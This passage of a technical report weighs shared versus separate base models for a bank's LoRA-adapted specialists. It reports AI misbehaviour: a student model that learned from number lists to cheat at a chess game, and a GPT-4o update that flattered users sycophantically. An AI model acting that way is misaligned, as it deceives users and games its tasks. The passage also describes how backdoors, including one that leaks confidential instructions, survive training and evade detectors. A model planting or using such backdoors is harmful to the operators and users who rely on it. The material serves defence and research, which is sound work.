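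Researchers had mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the correction is usually too weak, and that it points partly in the wrong direction. Their argument treats the model as a single layer. On an input with the trigger, the base pushes toward the attacker's answer with a force of b × σ(W). Here σ(W) is the strength of the matrix W, the most it can stretch any input, and b is the fraction of that strength that the backdoor uses. The adapter pushes back toward the right answer with a force of at least γ × a × σ(BA), where a is how much the correction favors the right answer, minus how much the trigger disturbs it. If a is positive, the right answer wins when

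γ > (b / a) × σ(W) / σ(BA)

If W is 50 times as strong as BA, b is 0.5 and a is 0.25, then γ has to exceed 100, but people who train adapters commonly set it to 1 or 2. Luong and Chen found that σ(BA) was far smaller than σ(W) in every layer they checked. Their models could already do much of the new task before fine-tuning, so the adapters had little to learn and their corrections stayed small. Raising γ far enough suppresses the backdoor, but very high settings also make the model worse at its task.

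Their remedy, RoRA, has three parts. During training, it randomly switches off some of the base's weights so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalizes corrections that line up with the base's strongest directions, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales each correction up to the strength of the matrix it corrects. On film reviews, RoRA cut the triggers' success rate to between 2% and 17% with about the same accuracy, and training took at most 17% longer. It was less reliable on the grammar task, where one kind of trigger still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

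These are small models that sort text into categories. The bank's specialists write whole answers, and nobody knows how scaling their adapters up that far would affect the writing. But a backdoor planted for one task can survive training on another. Luong and Chen used film reviews to plant the backdoors for the grammar test, and those proved the hardest to remove. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) also reports a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions and still worked about 40% of the time after the model was trained on an unrelated task, classifying news stories. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor.

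A second copy of the same base would contain the same backdoor, but a base from another developer probably would not, unless it descends from the same weights or both developers trained on the same poisoned text. This is a much stronger reason to use separate bases than the jailbreak figures are, because an attacker would have to compromise both developers to reach the whole fleet. The size of the benefit depends on how likely a base is to be poisoned, which no study here measures. Checking the downloaded file against the developer's published fingerprint rules out tampering in transit, but not poisoning during training.

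### Poisoned adapters and how to find them

Adapters are easier to poison than bases because anyone with a modest budget can train one and upload it to a public site. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a filter for prompts with smuggled instructions. Poisoning a small share of the training examples let a trigger get every smuggled instruction past the filter, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%, almost the same as with a clean adapter. With the same amount of poison, triggers worked 53% of the time on average at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. The filter was equally accurate at all three ranks.

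Lelle tried two ways of finding the poisoned adapters. The first, a behavioral test, runs the adapter on a set of test phrases and checks for answers that flip. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms. The second method uses only the adapter's weights and never runs the model. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 on the small Qwen model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing. The behavioral test also worked on the larger model, and on a small Llama, without any adjustment. But when the trigger was worded differently and no test phrase resembled it, one of the test's two measures failed completely.

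Other studies of weight-based detection also report excellent results that may not generalize. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarize each adapter in 20 numbers and report 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three model families. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one Llama model and trained a detector on those that had learned to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. It distinguished them perfectly from healthy adapters. But when Paul tested it on adapters made by writing changes directly into the weights, it rated every one of them healthier than every adapter that had learned the bad preference. The directly edited adapters produced only broken text, which anyone who ran them would have noticed, so the failure is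 less alarming. It still shows that a detector can learn the marks of one manufacturing method and miss those of another.

The bank could try to repair an adapter it already suspects. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the base is sound and uses it as a reference. The method measures how the base represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones, then nudges the adapted model back toward that pattern while it generates an answer. In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with five kinds of backdoor that unlock harmful answers, the triggers' average success rate fell from 77% to 39%, from 74% to 40% and from 78% to 50%. Task accuracy dropped by about two points. When the models were instead trained further on clean examples, the triggers' success rates barely changed.

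A backdoor that still works in 40% or 50% of tests is not fixed. Since an adapter is cheap to train, the bank would do better to discard a suspect one and train a replacement on examples it has checked. For adapters it trains itself, records of who supplied which examples are probably more useful than any detector.

**A second base can protect some specialists from a backdoor in the first base, but it doesn't help against a backdoor in an adapter.** An adapter's backdoor affects only the specialists that load it, unless the bank spreads it. The bank could do so by merging the adapter into the base and training the other adapters on the result, or by putting the same poisoned examples into every specialist's training set. Separate bases would not stop the shared examples from poisoning adapters on both.

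### Refusals lost in harmless training

An adapter can be unsafe even when the person training it means no harm. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. More recent measurements on LoRA also show that this can happen, but the size of the effect varies widely between them.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council ran the most careful of these studies, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They trained LoRA adapters on four models that already refused harmful requests. For each task they picked the most accurate adapter, as a company would, then asked it 1,840 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that a guard model judged harmful.

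| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science problems with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Llama 8B, the same size as the bank's base, changed by less than three points on every task and became safer on one. Qwen 4B started out much less safe than the others and became safer on three of the four tasks. The two alarming figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, are partly due to measurement error. After learning to answer with a single letter, the models often gave one-letter or garbled answers to harmful questions too, and the guard model labeled many of these as harmful.

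Whether training makes a model look safer or less safe can depend on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 8B looked safer on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety with the same base and mathematics problems, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a rise from 5.1% to 6.9%. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless LoRA training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When 5% of the training examples were openly harmful, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time, so a small amount of bad data matters far more than the choice of a harmless task.

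Some base models may be more likely than others to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how fragile a model's refusals are, computed before fine-tuning from the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. They then trained adapters for seven models on between 5 and 200 harmless instructions. Among the models that were safe to begin with, the one with the lowest fragility score complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on 200 instructions. The evidence is thin, with only 50 test questions, but such a score could help the bank choose a base.

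Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse during the first one or two passes through the training examples and then recovered. The bank should therefore be more suspicious of a specialist whose training stopped early.

Most of these specialists started from a base that already refused harmful requests. When the base has no safety training, the specialist's safety depends entirely on the adapter. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for eight professional fields on such bases in *You Snooze, You Lose*. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time when the training examples covered only the field, and 1.4% of the time when they also included refusals of harmful requests.

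Arazzi and colleagues then compared the weights of each unsafe adapter with those of its safe counterpart. The weight changes that made a medical adapter and a legal adapter safe pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so the bank can't compute one correction and add it to all 20 adapters. A trained translator that computes a different correction for each adapter cut attack success from about 70% to 13%, while keeping about 88% of the adapters' expertise. That could help someone who downloaded an adapter without its training data, but the bank has its own data and can mix refusals into it from the start.

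A sound base doesn't guarantee sound specialists, whether the 20 specialists share one base or each have their own, so the bank has to test each specialist after training. For a specialist that answers only "approve" or "refer", the usual harmful questions may produce nonsense, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues would advise rewriting them to fit that format.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

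So far, a fault in one adapter has affected only its own specialist. It can spread if the bank uses that specialist to write training examples for another, which is tempting because it is cheaper than paying people to write them.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an odd form of this, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. After discarding every answer that contained anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they then asked the student for its favorite animal, it named owls more often than before. This worked when teacher and student started from the same base, but not when their bases differed, as with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student.

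A plausible explanation is that the teacher's preference for owls slightly shifts which numbers it generates. A student with the same weights can most easily reproduce that shift by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference for owls. A student with different weights has to reproduce the shift in some other way.

Traits other than a liking for owls can pass in the same way, including harmful ones. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a harmless backdoor by training them to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers did so on 95.5% of such prompts. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists did so on 23.5%, and never for men's names. In another test, students learned from numbers alone to cheat at a computer chess game, and tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original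 model.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested how sharing a base affects what a student learns from a teacher. They had a teacher that was good at counting letters answer unrelated questions, then trained students on those answers. A student on the same base as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A student on a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special skill.

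The effect was uneven in the French experiment, where individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. These students had learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens as well as from the tokens it picked. A student that saw only the finished text needed 50 times as much text and reached at most 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much this matters in commercial training, where the examples are far more varied.

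LoRA seems to make the problem worse. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanished with full fine-tuning, was strongest at middle ranks and did not appear in Llama 3.1. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and use. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrects the result on rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the lowest ones. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest-rank students picked up the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank picked up the preference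 strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned ones.

The bank therefore faces a trade-off in choosing a rank, because a low rank limited the backdoors in Lelle's tests but lets hidden traits through more easily. The finding about standing instructions is also of little help, since a specialist normally runs with the same instructions it had in training.

A different base is a good but imperfect barrier here. Feng and colleagues got weak transfer between bases. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) passed a liking for Catholicism or the UK between model families using normal-looking text. Later work that Feng and colleagues cite attributes this to faint hints in the wording, which careful readers can often find. If the trait is in the meaning of the text, any model can learn it, whatever its weights.

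Suppose the bank's complaints specialist writes 10,000 sample replies to train the mortgage specialist. If the complaints adapter has a backdoor, some of that behavior could pass to the mortgage specialist because they share a base, even if staff read every reply and find nothing wrong. The bank can avoid most of this risk by using a model with a different base to write the samples. It would need that model only while preparing the data, so it would not have to keep a second base running for customers. However, Angell and colleagues found that training on another model's harmless answers can make jailbreaks carry over between the two models.

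Filtering the samples is a weaker protection. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that trace a behavior to the training text that caused it, and these methods did not reliably remove the effect. Testing the finished specialist works better if the tests are broad. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the animal they had been trained to like when asked for something ordinary, such as a short story.

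## What happens to the specialists when the base changes

When a developer releases a new version of the bank's base model, the bank's 20 adapters are still corrections to the old version's weights. The bank can retrain them, convert them or keep the old base running, and it has to test every specialist it moves to the new version. With one shared base, the bank has to do all this work at the same time, but a single repair can also protect all 20 specialists.

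### Why an adapter fits only one set of weights

Suppose the bank's base model rates one kind of loan file at 10 on a risk scale, and the bank wants 13. During training, the adapter learns to add 3. A new version of the base rates those files at 12. With the old adapter, the specialist now answers 15, which is further from 13 than the new base's 12 without an adapter.

Something similar happens in every adapted matrix. If the update changes W to W + ΔW, the specialist computes

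(W + ΔW)x′ + γBAx′

Training fitted B and A to W, so they don't account for ΔW. The input also changes from x to x′, because the update changed the earlier layers that produce it. The same adapter file therefore produces a different correction and adds it to the output of a different matrix.

This can happen even between two stages of one pretraining run. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes small add-ons that predict whether a partly trained model will answer a question correctly. When the researchers moved a LoRA add-on to later stages of the same run, its score fell from 0.67 to as low as 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Another type of add-on, which doesn't modify the model's weights, still scored about 0.75 at the end of the run.

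### Leaving the old adapter in place

The simplest response to an update is to attach the old adapter to the new base without retraining it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReLoRA* with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an adapter on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Then they continued the base's pretraining on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, and tried the old adapter after each stage.

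The adapter did worse on all four changed bases than on the original, but still better than using no adapter. Of the four, it worked best on the last, which had been through the most extra training. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news resembles the text Llama 3.1 was first trained on. The bank therefore can't tell from the size of an update how much worse its adapters will perform.

Copying a specialist's weight changes to a new base looks more successful when the result is compared with the new base alone. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues added the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on an instruction-following test rose by 46.9% over the plain Llama 3.1 base. This is compatible with the *ReLoRA* result, since copied changes can improve the new base a lot and still work less well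 than they did on the original base. A bank that already has a working specialist cares about how the copy compares with that specialist on its original base.

### Adapters that won't load, and adapters that load and do worse

Some updates change the model's architecture. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied how to transfer a phone user's personal adapter from one base model to the next. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, most of them with a different kind of attention. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. An adapter for the old model has matrices with no counterpart in the new one, so it visibly fails to load.

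Other updates keep the model's structure and change only its weights. Qwen3-4B and a later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, have the same layer structure and vocabulary, so an adapter trained on the first loads on the second without an error. Chen and colleagues tested this with adapters for 19 people, each trained to tag movies the way that person would. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, with declines for 18 of the 19 people. After the update, 23% of the previously correct answers were wrong.

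The second kind of failure is more dangerous for the bank because the specialist keeps producing fluent answers. The bank can easily guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the base in each adapter file and having the server refuse any adapter whose fingerprint doesn't match. Apple's system makes this kind of check, and developers who tried to load an adapter made for an earlier test version of the model got an error message.

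### Right answers that turn wrong

Retraining every adapter on the new base avoids the mismatch, but it doesn't keep each specialist's behavior the same. A negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and is wrong after it. Updates also turn some wrong answers right, and the two kinds of flip determine the new accuracy:

new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flips + positive flips

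with all four counted as shares of the same test. Suppose the bank updates its base, retrains its adapters and gives three specialists 1,000 test cases each:

| Specialist | Right before | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card disputes | 900 | 20 | 50 | 930 |
| Mortgages | 880 | 30 | 60 | 910 |
| Loan files | 950 | 50 | 20 | 920 |
| All three | 2,730 (91%) | 100 | 130 | 2,760 (92%) |

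The loan specialist's mistakes rise from 50 to 80, but a summary of the update would still look good because average accuracy rises by one point. Staff who have learned which files the specialist handles well will trust it on 50 that it now gets wrong.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, measured how common this is. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on old and new versions of several small models, using the same task data and method each time. On a test of everyday language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.74% to 72.91%, yet 10.27% of all answers flipped from right to wrong, or about 14% of those that had been right. Fewer answers flipped when the new model was much better. Going from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy on the same test by eight points, and 3.09% of all answers flipped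 from right to wrong.

Some of these flips probably come from retraining rather than the new base, since two adapters trained the same way on one base still disagree on some answers. The bank can measure how many by retraining a specialist on its old base and counting the flips. Only flips beyond that number come from the update.

Echterhoff and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to train the new adapter further on the task examples. Where it already predicts the right next token, it learns to match the new specialist, and elsewhere it learns to match the old one. For the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It helped much less when the old model was far weaker than the new one, and for Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on that test became slightly more common. The method also wasn't designed for updates that change the tokenizer.

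### Ways to carry the specialists over

More recent research is mostly about rebuilding an adapter without all the original training data. The best direct comparison is in *Heirloom*, which tested several methods on the 19 people's movie tags during three upgrades to new model generations. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the old specialist. The figures in brackets are negative flips as a share of the answers the old specialist got right. *MUSCLE* counts flips as a share of all answers, so its figures run lower.

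| Method | Data needed from the user | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Inputs and correct answers | +2.4 (21%) | +2.3 (15%) | +0.1 (17%) |
| Learning from the old specialist | Inputs only | +1.9 (14%) | +0.6 (15%) | −0.3 (13%) |
| Learning from it on synthetic inputs, with Trans-LoRA's filter | None | −1.3 (15%) | −2.1 (16%) | −1.5 (13%) |
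| Projecting the old weights with LoRASuite | None | not tested | not tested | −48.1 (90%) |
| Dropping the personal adapter for a general one | None | −15.4 (47%) | −12.1 (38%) | −13.7 (38%) |

**Retraining** needs the original labeled examples, and a company that has kept them should probably try it first. It recovered all the lost accuracy in these tests, but only with new training settings, so the bank can't just rerun its old training script. When Chen and colleagues reused the old base's settings, the retrained adapters ended 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old ones.

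The computing cost of retraining 20 adapters is small. Xu and colleagues report that training one adapter on a moderately sized dataset typically takes four hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, the bank would need 80 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $400 even at the rental price of a newer, more expensive GPU. An operator with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 GPU-hours for each update of the base model.

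**Reusing the old adapter as a starting point** can reduce that time. *ReLoRA* starts from a mixture of two things it already has:

starting adapter = α × (the base's own change) + β × (the old adapter)

It first compresses the base's change into a low-rank form that fits the adapter. Then it tries about 20 settings of α and β on 512 labeled examples and retrains from the best one. On a test that sorts messages into 20 topics, the mixture scored 35.6% with α and β both at 1, and 77.2% with α at 0.6 and β at 1.9. In the main experiments, the best β was always above 1, which suggests that the old adapter is still useful but too weak for the new base.

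Over six tasks, *ReLoRA* took 5,437 minutes in total and reached an average accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 12,628 minutes and 88.8% for retraining from scratch. Continuing to train the old adapter on the new base took 6,671 minutes and reached 89.2%, so a special method isn't needed for much of the improvement over retraining. *ReLoRA* still requires the labeled examples, and the old and new bases must have the same shape.

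The updates in that study were also fairly mild, because Xu and colleagues simulated them by training the base further with LoRA. With the real Qwen3-4B update, Chen and colleagues found that retraining from the old adapter gave results one point worse than retraining from a general adapter for the new base. The bank could try both starting points on one specialist before retraining the other 19.

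**Projecting the weights** means rewriting the old adapter in terms of the new model's layers, without training. LoRA-X and Cross-LoRA do this by matching directions in the old weight matrices to directions in the new ones, then expressing the old correction along the new directions. In principle this needs no examples, only the two sets of weights. It depends on the two models having layers that do roughly the same job, which may not be true of a new generation.

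The evidence on these methods conflicts. *LoRASuite* (2025) matches layers and attention heads between the two models, then fine-tunes briefly. It reports beating full retraining on mathematics by an average of 1.4 points with MiniCPM models and 6.6 points with Qwen models. In *Heirloom*, an adapter converted with the same mapping scored 8.9% on Phi before any fine-tuning, while the new base with no adapter scored 26.3%. Fine-tuning on up to 100 labeled examples raised the converted adapter's score only to 26.2%. *Heirloom* reimplemented the mapping from the published equations because the released software didn't support Phi, so this may not be a fair test. The result is still a good reason to check adapters after converting them.

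**Synthetic data** helps when the original examples are gone. Trans-LoRA, a method from 2024, uses a language model to write new inputs for the task, filters out those that don't resemble the real ones and has the old specialist answer the rest. The new adapter is then trained on these answers. Chen and colleagues used only the filter, combined with their own training method, and their results came within about two points of the old specialist. The filter made little difference. Synthetic inputs are weakest on rare cases that a model is unlikely to generate, which are where the bank most needs accuracy.

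**Learning from the old specialist on real inputs** is *Heirloom*'s main proposal. The phone runs the old specialist on up to 128 stored inputs and records the probability the specialist gives each possible answer. The phone then unloads the old base, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities. The two models can have different tokenizers because the method compares whole answers, such as "dark comedy", rather than individual tokens. On one phone, an upgrade to the 4-billion-parameter model took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

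Much of the benefit comes from what the old specialist has learned. When a general adapter answered the same inputs instead, the new specialist's accuracy was 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old one's. The method also needs enough inputs. On a second task, predicting people's product ratings, the new specialist scored 0.9 points below the old one with 128 inputs and 0.7 points above it with all 450. For writing headlines, where there is no fixed list of answers, retraining on the user's own headlines was still clearly better than this method.

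A specialist that learns from its predecessor also learns the predecessor's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could pass on biases this way. If the bank is changing bases because it suspects a backdoor or unwanted behavior in the old one, it should retrain on examples it has checked, without using the old specialist.

### When somebody else sets the date

The bank has its own copy of an open base, so it can put off an update for years. A company that builds specialists on someone else's platform may have to switch bases when the platform does.

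The clearest case is Apple's on-device model. Apple told developers to re-evaluate each adapter for every model version, and according to Chen and colleagues, the model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. When a developer asked on Apple's forum for a training toolkit that would work with the next operating system, the reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. Methods for carrying adapters over to a new base model don't help if the platform won't load adapters. A second thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, points developers to a different framework called Core AI.

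OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page says that since July 2, 2026, organizations that haven't recently used a fine-tuned model can't create new ones. Other existing customers lose this ability on January 6, 2027. Their existing specialists will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. After January 6, a customer whose base is retired can't retrain on a newer OpenAI base and will have to either write a long prompt for a general model or move to another company.

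OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, unless it has to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Customers may also have to find new testing tools in the same period, because OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where developers ran their own tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

Microsoft hosts many of the same OpenAI models on a different schedule, so a customer's deadline can depend on the host as much as on the model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, Microsoft will end training no earlier than April 14, 2027, and will switch off the specialists on October 14, 2027. Under Microsoft's general retirement rules, requests to a retired model return an error. In February 2026, Microsoft also extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026,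 *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

A second base from another company offers partial protection, since two companies are unlikely to retire their models in the same month. The bank still has to move the specialists on the retired base, and it needs their training examples to do that well. Keeping those examples, with the correct answers, outside the host's platform costs very little and helps with the move to whichever base the bank uses next.

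### One bad update for every user

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they described bad decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

This was a regression, a loss of quality that comes with a new version. OpenAI later explained that the update had looked good in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT then got the same change within about a day, whatever they used it for.

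A shared base would spread a fault like ChatGPT's across a fleet of LoRA specialists in the same way. If a new base agreed too readily with whatever it read, the bank's complaints specialist might concede every claim and its loan specialist might accept every applicant's explanation. Each specialist's tests might miss this because they would be designed to check accuracy on ordinary files. The adapters might also suppress the tendency in some specialists but not others.

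Sharing one model spread the damage widely, but it also made recovery quick because OpenAI didn't have to repair each use of ChatGPT separately. OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about another day. Developers who had chosen a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o for their own products never received the update.

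Users can also object to an update that isn't faulty. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying customers said they needed more time to move their work over (OpenAI, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026.

### One repair for 20 specialists

A shared base helps when the bank needs to fix the same problem in every specialist. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on all 20 specialists. The bank has one team, which needs three days to repair a base and half a day to retest each specialist on the repaired base. The team releases each specialist as soon as it passes.

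With one base, the first specialist is safe after 3.5 days and the last after 13, and the specialists' combined exposure is 165 days. With 20 bases, the team spends 3.5 days on each in turn, so the last specialist is safe after 70 days and the combined exposure is 735 days.

This comparison is unfair to separate bases, because a jailbreak may not work on all of them. If it works on only 12 of the 20, about the number that the figures for different pretraining runs imply, the total falls to 273 specialist-days. Separate bases come out ahead once the jailbreak works on nine or fewer. **For a weakness that most models have, a shared base leaves the fleet exposed for less time, even though it exposes every specialist at the start.**

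The bank can get part of this benefit without a shared base. A guard model works the same way with any base, so one change to the guard protects all 20 specialists. The bank can also add a sentence to every specialist's instructions in an afternoon. A shared base matters most for repairs that have to change the weights.

### A repair that ships as an adapter

Repairing the base by changing its weights would again leave the bank with 20 adapters that no longer fit. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested a very small adapter that makes a model behave more safely without changing the base's weights. An operator can add it, remove it or change its strength while the model is running.

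They began with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should act. Another model wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the document's principles, none of them containing a jailbreak or an openly harmful request. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one adapter on these texts and a second on similar texts about careful work that said nothing about values. Subtracting the second from the first removes what the two have in common, such as the style of the writing:

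ΔS = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

C stands for the constitution texts and K for the control texts. Each adapter has rank 4, so the difference has rank 8. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference has about 426,000 parameters and takes up less than 1 MB at 16 bits.

On that model, the repair cut by about 30 percentage points the success rate of multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker works toward a harmful request over several messages. Written safety instructions worked about as well as the repair against simple one-message jailbreaks but much worse against multi-turn ones, and they stopped helping when a long text came between the instructions and the attack. This matters for the bank's specialists that read long documents. The effects on three other model families, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were somewhat smaller and more variable.

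The repair made the Qwen model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and it lowered the model's scores in coding and in using software tools. A bank that added the repair to every specialist would see these losses in all of them. But the repair's strength is adjustable, so the bank could use it at full strength on its eight public specialists and at lower strength on the internal specialists that help programmers.

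Because corrections add up, each specialist would use

W + γBA + αΔS

where α is the strength of the repair. The bank could combine the last two terms into one adapter file, of rank 24 if its own adapter has rank 16. It could then release the repair to one specialist at a time, and W would never change. With 20 different bases, it would probably need 20 versions of the repair, since ΔS has to match the shape of W just as any other adapter does.

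It is unclear whether the repair would work on top of a task adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja report results for general assistants, and a mortgage adapter changes the inputs that the repair receives. Another reason for doubt is the earlier finding that a medical adapter and a legal adapter needed nearly unrelated safety corrections. The bank would have to rerun its jailbreak and ordinary tests on each combination.

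Lowet and Kurzeja had a more encouraging result. They trained most of their repairs on a model that had only been pretrained, then moved them without further training to the finished assistant built from it. Training the repairs directly on the assistant was not consistently better. This seems to contradict *Heirloom*, where a copied adapter lost seven points after an update to the same model. Perhaps a general tendency to act safely survives a change in the weights better than one person's exact choice among 15 movie tags. If so, an update would probably harm the bank's most precise specialists most.

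### Pinning, trial releases and staged rollout

Pinning means staying on one exact version of the base until somebody decides to change it. It protects the bank from surprises like the sycophantic update and makes clear which version each test result applies to. But a pinned base keeps its known weaknesses and old knowledge, and on a hosted platform it is available only until its retirement date. If the bank skips several updates, it may face a bigger change later, perhaps to a model with a different shape. Pinning therefore lets the bank choose when to do the work of updating, but seldom removes that work.

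How much work there is depends less on the number of bases than one might expect. If each base has two updates a year and the bank accepts them all, the yearly totals are:

| | One base | Two bases | 20 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a new base version | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Retests of individual specialists | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Specialists to retest after one update | 20 | 8 or 12 | 1 |

Every specialist needs two retests a year, whether the base is shared or separate, because its base changes twice. Separate bases add tests of the bases themselves, but they spread the specialist retests through the year, while a shared base requires 20 at once. If a retest takes two person-days, each update of the shared base takes 40 person-days of retesting, not counting any approval the bank needs before it can change a model. That labor costs far more than the 80 GPU-hours of retraining.

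The bank can spread out the work without permanently running more bases. In a staged rollout, it loads the new base next to the old one and moves a few specialists at a time, starting with internal ones whose mistakes staff would catch. This takes another 16 GB of GPU memory during the rollout. The server has to switch each specialist's adapter and base together, both when upgrading and when rolling back. If the bank restores the old base but not the old adapter, it creates the same silent mismatch.

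Some specialists may do worse on the new base however carefully the bank retrains them. The bank can leave those on the old base and move the rest. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarizes Microsoft's advice on moving applications to new models, including a worked example that ends with this kind of split. Microsoft also warns that a new model can silently change the format of its answers or the way it uses software tools. If another program at the bank reads the loan specialist's output, a changed heading could make that program fail even if every loan decision is right.

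Microsoft also recommends a trial release, which sends a small share of real requests to the new version before everyone gets it. This can catch problems that stored test cases miss, but it needs a lot of traffic. If a specialist's error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, the bank needs roughly 800 checked answers from the new version to detect the change reliably. With 5% of requests going to the trial, a specialist that receives two requests per second produces that many answers in a little over two hours, while one that receives ten requests an hour takes more than two months.

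Sixteen of the bank's 20 specialists get that little traffic on an ordinary day. For them, the bank can run both versions on every request, send the customer only the old version's answer and compare the two afterwards. Each specialist then produces 800 pairs of answers in less than four days. Staff can start with the pairs that disagree, since these include every negative flip. They still need to check some of the pairs that agree, because both versions can make the same mistake.

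## What regulators and safety standards say about shared components

As of December 2026, none of the main rules on banking, medical devices or AI requires an organisation to run its specialists on separate base models. Regulators mostly want it to know what its systems share, test changes to the shared parts and have a way to keep working if a shared part fails. Nuclear regulators sometimes require different components, but only for systems that have to back each other up, which most of the bank's specialists don't do.

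### Guidance for US banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to assess the risk of their models together as well as individually, because common data, assumptions or methods could make several models go wrong at once.

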